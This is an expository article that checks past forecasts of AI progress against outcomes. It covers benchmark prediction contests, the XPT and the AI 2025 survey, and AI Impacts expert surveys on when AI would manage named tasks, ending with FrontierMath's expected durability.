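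The forecasters did worst on MATH. AI scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the 52% they had expected for 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%. Both scores were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The vision forecasts were much closer. The best video system scored 75.3%, against a prediction of 73.0%, and the best score on the altered photographs was 66.6%, against a prediction of 70.4%. Steinhardt found the shortfall on altered photographs somewhat worrying, because resistance to attack is a safety property and was improving slowly while capabilities improved fast.

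Steinhardt also made forecasts for the second year, and published them with the reasoning in July 2022. By June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and GPT-4's score on MMLU was at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer and did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned at the time that Hypermind's median of 72.5% for MMLU looked too low, because combining two already published methods would give about 74.2%.

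Two good results could be luck, so Steinhardt also reviewed the reasoning behind the forecasts. Most of the improvements on the original list had happened, more than Steinhardt had expected. The list left out an important source of progress, the additional data that developers usually use to train bigger models. The contest rules also made the forecast look more accurate. The OpenAI paper that set the record on MATH included a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method's training data broke the rules. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been too low instead of slightly too high. The rules also barred calculators, so they would have excluded a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code and scored 84.3% soon after the deadline.

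### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It involved 89 superforecasters, 80 experts and 172 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

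By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, including three about the scores of language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had placed on the actual outcomes:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If we read these figures as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, the real scores fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' predictions, and the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts'. Both groups expected too little progress, but the experts' errors were small enough to be due to chance. The superforecasters' errors are harder to explain by chance, and their error was even larger on a question about the mathematical olympiad.

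Part of the experts' advantage came from knowing what AI could already do. On June 30, 2022, Google's language model Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%. Many superforecasters seem to have missed the news when they made their first forecasts. They put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024, just five percentage points above Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts a good deal by the final stage. The experts, who were more likely to have heard about Minerva, had a median forecast of 80%.

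Some people had information that even the experts lacked. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT stayed out of the MMLU questions after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. AI companies test their models before release, so a forecaster without inside information is partly predicting when a company will publish a score it already has.

The superforecasters were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. The experts were less wrong about language models, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the AI results don't show that the experts were better forecasters overall.

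### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasts. Forecasts ranged from six months to more than six years ahead. The questions covered benchmark scores, but also computing power, the number of research papers in particular subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly, and Open Philanthropy (2023) compared the outcomes with the crowd's combined forecasts at the time each question closed.

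The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. It may also have slightly overestimated the economic indicators. These errors cancelled out across all 69 questions, so the overall outcome percentiles were spread evenly and showed no sign of bias.

These results are weak evidence that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly everywhere else, partly because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. Several questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. These machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading ones had no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers mainly use. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference dates than on the field's growth. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release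 of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Despite the prize money, the forecasts were not especially accurate. Metaculus rates forecasts of quantities with a log score, which is higher when forecasters put more probability near the actual value and zero when they spread it evenly over the whole range. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site and makes them harder. That is a reasonable point, but within the tournament, forecasts on questions with longer waits did not score noticeably worse.

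When the crowd overestimated progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th. The crowd was therefore overconfident as well as biased, and its bias depended on what it was forecasting.

### Why the early forecasts were too low

Hypermind's website may have contributed to the 2022 misses because it limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's own 90% interval without the limit. The limit mattered much less on MATH, where Lifland thought the result would very probably still have been above the 95th percentile. It also can't explain why the median forecast on MATH was 37.6 percentage points too low, since it affected how wide people made their distributions, not where they put the middle.

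Low pay is not a good explanation either. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best score on MATH in 2026. The group used software that let its members enter any distribution. AI's score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

In the XPT, individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, or one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on questions like these, so the results don't show that forecasters would have done better on MATH by extending existing trends.

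In 2021 there was little trend to extrapolate on MATH, because researchers had tested only a few models on it. The best had scored 6.9%, and no reasonable line through those results reaches 50% within a year.

The history of other benchmarks would have been more useful. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A forecaster who knew of such cases might still have given a median of 13% for MATH, but would have assigned a reasonable probability to a score of 50%. The forecasters' error on MMLU in 2023 was less excusable, because their median was below the score they could have worked out from published methods.

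The 2022 misses look most like a single underestimate of progress in language models, and so do the three XPT misses. In Steinhardt's contest, scores on both language benchmarks ended far above the forecasts, while scores on both vision benchmarks ended near them.

Surprise at how fast language models improved doesn't fully explain these misses. The biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament included image benchmarks as well as text, and the analysis found no obvious common cause. Hypermind's forecasters saw MMLU scores rise above their interval in 2022, then set their range too low again the following year. By then they knew how fast language models could improve, so their second miss is better evidence of poor forecasting than their first.

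### The AI 2025 survey

In December 2024, AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, opened a survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and posts on X, and later ranked them on a public leaderboard. The participants were not typical of people who work in AI or of the public. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all participants expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

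The survey included five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software faults), Cybench (computer security), FrontierMath (mathematics), RE-Bench and OSWorld. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. A score of 0 means no improvement on the supplied code, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution, so scores above 1 are possible. OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

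While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which greatly raised the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The table therefore has two starting scores. The last column is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, both measured from the later starting score. Since both gains cover the same period, the ratio is a pace multiplier.

| Benchmark | Start | Start after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
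|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

These forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021. Scores rose more than the median participant predicted on four of the five benchmarks, but the difference was tiny on two of them. On the fifth, SWE-bench Verified, scores rose only a little over half as much as predicted.

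The starting score has a large effect on some of these ratios and almost none on others. If *B* is the starting score, *F* the forecast and *R* the result, then

(*R* − *B*) / (*F* − *B*) = 1 + (*R* − *F*) / (*F* − *B*).

The miss, *R* − *F*, doesn't depend on the starting score, but the predicted gain shrinks as the starting score rises. The same miss therefore moves the ratio of actual to predicted gain further from 1. On SWE-bench Verified, the miss was −7.1 points. The predicted gain was 33 points from a starting score of 55.0%, for a ratio of 0.78, and 16.3 points from 71.7%, for a ratio of 0.56. On FrontierMath, the miss was only 0.7 points, so the ratio is close to 1 from either starting score.

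The later starting score is not right for every entrant. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* divides the entrants on the leaderboard into 138 who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. AI Digest updated the reference scores on its form several weeks after opening the survey, and some entrants still started from 55% in their written explanations. For entrants who started from 55%, 0.78 is the fairer figure.

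On FrontierMath, people who answered before o3 had a median forecast about 30% below the eventual score, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because it fell between the two. OpenAI measured the starting score of 24% itself, whereas Epoch AI measured the final score. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was only 18.7%.

Converting the scores from percentage points to log odds, which item response theory uses, raises the ratio on Cybench to 1.93 and lowers the one on SWE-bench Verified to 0.48. The other ratios barely change. The two largest errors therefore look larger, but their direction stays the same.

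Some of the results are also less certain than the table suggests. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the first and last scores come from rather different tests. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3%, which would make the ratio 1.18, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and stronger models that no one tested might have scored higher. The 82% on Cybench is Claude Opus 4.5's score of 32 out of 39. Anthropic had not rebuilt the 40th task, but one task makes little difference, since 20 percentage points is about eight tasks.

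Participants who explained their Cybench forecasts gave two main reasons for expecting a low score. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the trend. Others based their forecasts on what AI companies would publicize rather than on what AI could do. They expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny.

Many participants expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified, reasoning that AI companies were working hard on this test and that scores usually rise quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds both arguments sensible and isn't sure why they failed. One clue is that the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to do slightly better than all of them combined.

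About a third of the participants also gave 80% intervals. The share of intervals that contained the result ran from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, with an average close to 80%. People had therefore judged their own uncertainty about right. But everyone was predicting the same five numbers, so hundreds of good intervals are much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate successes would be. (They did worse on AI companies' revenue, which they greatly underestimated.)

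### Better forecasters, or more optimistic ones?

The 2021 forecasts were far too low, and the 2025 forecasts were about right. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, or AI Digest may have attracted people who always expect fast progress, and progress happened to be fast in 2025.

A few forecasters did learn from earlier results. Steinhardt raised the second year's forecasts after seeing the first year's results. One XPT participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Todd admits to making forecasts in early 2025 that were too low. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd stopped doing this by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

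But experts in general still expected too little progress in late 2025. In the fourth round of the LEAP panel, from 20 November to 20 December, they forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

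That result is uncertain because the set contained only 15 problems. As a reader pointed out, no model had previously solved more than one of them, although the best four had solved three between them. The experts were in effect predicting a rise from one problem to two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Its score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so another set of equal difficulty could easily have given 20% or 45%, though even 20% would have beaten the forecast for 2026 a year early. The organisers also replace the problems regularly, which may be why Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

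Forecasts for FrontierMath can be compared more directly. AI Digest's participants, a group of newsletter readers, predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. The typical panellist therefore gave a lower number than AI Digest's participants, despite having seen more of the year's progress and forecasting a date twelve months later. This suggests that not all forecasters had learned from the earlier misses. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

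Epoch AI grouped AI Digest's participants by when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. Nine in ten of all the participants expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison is mostly among optimists and doesn't show how well sceptics would have done.

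The better results for 2025 therefore seem to be due more to who took part than to a general improvement in forecasting. To confirm this, we would need the same people to answer similar questions every year, which LEAP has only recently begun to arrange.

One careful forecaster's record suggests that forecasters may not improve steadily. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the AI 2025 survey, scored the survey's answers in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had predicted too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts, including a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, Cotra wrote in the blog's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

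### Forecasts still open in December 2026

Several forecasts for the end of 2026 were still open in early December, and the ones that people can already judge are not a fair sample. If a forecaster predicts that the year's best score will be 14% and a model scores 33% in January, the forecast is already too low, but nobody can call a forecast of 60% too high until the year is over. A list of misses made before the deadline will therefore contain mostly forecasts that were too low, even if just as many turn out to be too high.

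The final score for LEAP's LiveCodeBench Pro question was not settled, but the median expert's forecast of 14% was already too low, because the best score had passed it and can't go down.

In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours, the median expert 3.4 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

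Measured in doublings, that was almost nine tenths of the growth the experts had expected over more than eight months. It immediately exceeded the public's forecast and was just short of the other two groups' forecasts. Todd, who had predicted 6 hours, wrote in October that his prediction seemed on track. The question won't resolve until after 31 December.

The answer to LEAP's question about ForecastBench, a test of how well AI predicts real events, depends on what counts as beating people. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the panel's published summary, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably drawn level with the superforecasters.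 AI systems had matched them in May on questions answerable largely by looking up data, and one system now also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which more often require judgement about unusual events.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes such comparisons. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from July 2024, when individual superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI now forecasts as well as the best human teams, but it matters less for LEAP's question, which concerned that fixed score, as the published summary words it. The panel's median forecast looks about two years too late on that question, if AI's lead holds up as more results come in.

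AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The benchmark questions included the Epoch Capabilities Index and the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Neither had resolved by early December, so it was too early to tell whether the participants had predicted as well as they had for 2025.

Prediction markets on the same questions show how expectations changed during the year. The best ECI score at the start of 2026 was 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's forecast of 169 for the end of the year continued that trend. By April, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174, which would be a rise about a third larger than Cotra had predicted.

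The time horizon shows a similar shift. Cotra's forecast of a rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours implies a doubling about every five months. In March the odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median just under four months. This question may also be hard to settle. Its rules allow a new collection of METR tasks only if it is a clear successor, with questions of comparable difficulty at the same length. Whoever resolves it will have to decide whether METR's more open-ended tasks of November 2026 are as hard as old tasks of the same length.

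## Checking expert surveys on when AI would manage named tasks

Forecasts of benchmark scores cover only what benchmarks can measure. Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led surveys that ask machine-learning researchers when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay or proving new theorems. Her team has run four of these surveys with nearly the same questions, and some of the predicted dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked.

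### Who answered, and how their answers became a date

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 (21%) of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied. They had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey drew 738 people from the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey held a year later, when the team widened the pool to six conferences and journals and received replies from 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15%. The fourth survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a response rate of 10% and says that 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by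 mistake.

The surveys question people who publish at research venues where the leading AI companies now publish less, so the latest survey probably includes too few of those companies' staff. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely than average to answer the 2023 survey, so a fully representative sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates.

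Each person answered questions about only a few tasks. In 2023 each task received about 250 estimates, but in 2016 the date for the video game StarCraft came from only 24 people. Respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. AI can therefore pass a milestone without anyone demonstrating it.

Half the respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed years). The team then worked in three steps:

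1. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers.
2. For each future year, they averaged the probabilities from all the curves.
3. They took the year in which the average passed 50% as the median date.

If three people put the chance of a task by 2035 at 90%, 50% and 4%, the average is 48%, and the median date falls soon after 2035. The typical respondent may have given a quite different year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 answers and found that the shape of the individual curves hardly affects the result, while taking the median of the probabilities in step 2 instead of their average changes it much more.

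### How the wording moves the date

The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions are logically equivalent, but people answer them differently. In 2023 the team asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task. The median answer was 20 years. Others were asked how likely this was within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. Their median reached 50% only when the period was 40 years. After the fitting and averaging, the fixed-probabilities version gave a median of 17 years and the fixed-years version 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

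The gap between the forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" is even larger. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the median date for every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of about 70 years, but they suggest several possible causes. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs and name one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more cautious. Some may have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told not to. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

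Adamczewski combined the two questions and got a median of 2073, so the same survey can support 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the date when researchers expect human-level AI. He found that the press reported the earliest date far more often than the latest. A claim that researchers were wrong by a certain number of years is unclear unless it says which question it refers to.

### Eleven tasks and their dates

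Forecasts about named tasks are easier to check than forecasts of human-level AI, but someone still has to judge when AI managed each task. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* compares the surveys' forecasts for writing and coding with what language models could do by 2023. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, gives a date for speech recognition. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the forecasts for all 32 tasks in the first survey. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked researchers about many of the same tasks again in 2019. The dates for poker and StarCraft come from two 2019 papers, one in *Science* on the poker program Pluribus and one in *Nature* on DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar. The source for the mathematics contest is AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI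 forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and the source for machine-learning research is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

| Task | Survey | Median date | Arguably done | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | 2020 or later | Zhang and colleagues |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | Pluribus paper |
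| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | After February 2023 | Levermore |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2016 | 2022 | 2019 | AlphaStar paper |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2016 | 2024 | 2017 | Karnofsky |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | 2022 | Planned Obsolescence |
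| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2016 | 2026 | 2022 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | By September 2026 | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

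Most of these verdicts are open to dispute. AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft players, which is easier than beating the best players half the time. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables but never entered the World Series of Poker, where even the best player usually loses. The speech result comes from recorded telephone calls, which do little to test accents and noise. The essay task also requires passing plagiarism detectors.

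The Putnam verdict is based on a different contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 out of 42 points. That was not a perfect score, but after the Riemann proof of November 2026 it would be hard to argue for a date much later than that. A strict reader could still object that AI did not find the proof alone. The machine-learning paper is the weakest case because it passed peer review only at a conference workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

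The two late dates are inferences. Researchers in the 2019 survey still expected Angry Birds to take until late 2022, which suggests that nobody had done it when they were surveyed. Levermore found in February 2023 that robotics had progressed more slowly than the experts had expected, and laundry was the only robotics task whose median date had passed.

Sources differ slightly on the dates the experts predicted. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2026, but the combined median in the 2017 paper was 8.2 years, which gives 2024. The 2026 date may be based on answers to only one version of the question.

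### Were the dates too late on average?

AI managed nine of the eleven tasks before the median date experts forecast, with a median lead of four years. But eleven tasks with known outcomes are a poor sample. Levermore's review is a better test because it covers every task in the 2016 survey, including those AI has not yet managed.

A task had to be feasible within a year to count, so Levermore compared what AI companies had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. To find how many tasks the experts had expected by then, Levermore added up their rough probabilities:

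4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% ≈ 9.

Levermore judged that AI had managed 10 of the tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The experts' Brier score was 0.19. It would have been worse, at 0.26 or 0.27, if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long or correspondingly less time. Two days later Levermore changed the verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining moves in games, which raised the score to 0.21 but did not change the conclusion. Up to early 2023, then, the 2016 dates were about right on average.

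The 2022 survey's forecasts were less accurate than the first survey's, even though the researchers who responded had six more years of evidence and were forecasting over a much shorter period. They expected AI to take years to manage the history essay and the open-ended questions, but according to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 managed both within months.

### Did the tasks come in the predicted order?

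Experts can get the average date right and still be wrong about which tasks are hard. If they can judge difficulty at all, AI should master the tasks in roughly the order they predicted.

Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts, so that each task received the dates meant for another. The Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.31, which suggests that the experts knew something about the order in which AI would manage the tasks. But that was a single random shuffle, and it scored worse than the average shuffle would. Levermore had rounded the forecasts to 10% for 24 tasks, 50% for seven and 90% for one. With ten tasks done, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

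The experts did only slightly better than someone who expected AI to manage nine of the 32 tasks but had no idea which. That person would have given each task a 28% chance and scored about 0.22, compared with the experts' 0.19 or 0.21. The rounding counts against the experts, so their real advantage was probably larger.

The nine tasks from the 2016 survey in the table allow a rough check of whether experts predicted the right order. Seven of them have a definite outcome date, which gives 21 pairs to compare, three of which are ties. In 16 of the other 18 pairs, the task with the earlier median predicted date also came first. Guessing would get nine right on average. Both errors involve speech recognition, which came before poker and StarCraft although the experts had predicted it would come after them.

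We don't know when AI managed Angry Birds or laundry, or whether it has, but we know that some other tasks came first. Including these comparisons adds eight pairs, of which the experts ordered only one correctly, so their total falls to 17 of 26, or 65%. This result could easily change, because it depends on disputed verdicts about nine of the 32 tasks, and one task can affect several pairs. It does show how much more accurate a ranking can look when tasks without a date are left out.

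Both Levermore and Planned Obsolescence found that language and programming advanced faster than experts had expected in 2016, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. In 2023, the researchers surveyed expected AI to take 27 years to solve open mathematical problems, the longest estimate for any of the 39 tasks. AI solved one about three years later.

The surveyed researchers may have misjudged their own profession in the same way. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which existing occupation would be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs. In 2016, the median forecast for automating AI research was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgery.

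AI has not replaced AI researchers. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent work for each workday of human work. Predicting that AI will replace AI researchers only near the end of the century or later now looks much too late, and AI may well replace them before it replaces surgeons.

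### How the medians moved

The date for human-level AI has become earlier in every survey, though at first only barely.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Forecasts should change when new evidence arrives, so a single revision doesn't suggest a mistake. But forecasters who use their evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would make it immediately. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that they were slow to learn. Three revisions is a short run, though, and the dates for all occupations moved later before they moved earlier.

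The fall from 2061 to 2042 is larger than it looks, because the date should move later if years pass uneventfully. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, provided it has not arrived already. If the median is 45 years away in 2016, it will still be 45 years away in 2024, so the date moves from 2061 to 2069. The 2024 respondents gave a date 27 years earlier than that. They evidently thought the first group's date was too late, but human-level AI on this definition has not arrived, so they could be wrong too.

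In 2016, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025. The date given the same 10% chance was 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 2016 respondents therefore had an earlier 10% date than the two later groups, even though their median date was later.

Experts' predicted dates for individual tasks moved in both directions. Between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 21 of 32 dates became earlier and 11 became later, and the average shift was one year earlier. From 2016 to 2023, the date for publishable mathematical research moved from 2059 to 2045, but the date for working out the physical laws of a virtual world moved from 2031 to 2035. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 dates were earlier in 2019 than in 2016. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that they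 had reworded many questions. Some of their shifts may therefore come from the wording.

### Tasks that AI has not yet done

Researchers may have consistently underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI managed most of the tasks in the table earlier than they predicted, later respondents gave an earlier main date, and Todd found that experts' more recent forecasts were also too slow.

But a list of completed tasks is biased towards those that AI managed earlier than predicted. Suppose experts predict 2026 for two tasks, and AI manages one in 2023 and the other in 2029. Their average error is zero. A reviewer who lists completed tasks at the end of 2026 will find only the first and report that the experts' predictions were three years too late. A task with a median predicted date of 2050 can be on that list only if AI managed it at least 24 years early.

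This bias probably explains part of the four-year lead in the table, but it can't explain the results in mathematics. If the 2016 survey had contained hundreds of tasks with distant predicted dates, AI would have managed a few very early by luck. But it contained only three with a median prediction more than 20 years away: the Putnam contest, publishable mathematical research and a best-selling novel. AI has very probably managed the Putnam contest, in about a quarter of the predicted time.

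A fairer test of the whole survey became possible in mid-2026, when the median dates for 20 of its 32 tasks had passed. If the respondents were well calibrated, AI should have managed more than half of those 20, but not all of them. A reviewer would have to judge every one, including those that are hard to assess. One task requires a robot to assemble any LEGO set from the instructions without specialised hardware. Another requires an automated telephone bank to serve customers as well as human operators do "without annoying customers more than humans", so the reviewer would need a measure of annoyance.

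## Checking how long tests built to be hard were expected to last

Mathematics problems with numerical answers can be marked without subjective judgment, so tests made of them give some of the cleanest cases for checking predictions, especially when the makers choose problems that the best AI systems at the time fail. The makers know what current systems can do, publish the first scores, and often say how long they expect the test to stay hard. But they also have a reason to be hopeful, because they want the test to stay useful, so it helps to compare their expectations with those of outside forecasters.

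Karnofsky gives an early example, the Winograd schemas of 2010 and 2011. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the system has to say what is too big. The designers argued that tricks based on word order would not work. In 2016 a contest offered a cash prize for 90% accuracy, roughly the human level, and the best entrants barely beat guessing. By 2019 AI systems had reached 90%, but researchers suspected that they were exploiting quirks in the questions. The test had lasted most of a decade, but this suspicion cast doubt on the designers' claim about what a high score would prove.

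In January 2025 Karnofsky wrote that it now seemed difficult to create any durable benchmark. The tests of the next two years mostly support this.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. Its first three tiers have about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level, and the best AI system at launch solved about 2%. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He recalls a feeling at the time that the benchmark would remain hard for years and that machines would not exceed 5%. Because this is a later recollection, it can't be checked like a forecast recorded at the time. If people did expect this, OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model proved them wrong within weeks.

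Epoch AI then built a harder Tier 4. In May 2025 it flew thirty mathematicians, including Yang-Hui He, to Berkeley to write problems that would occupy a professional or a very gifted graduate student. Each answer had to be a single exact number with at least about 20 digits, which rules out guessing and lets a program mark the answers. Epoch AI described some of the problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026).

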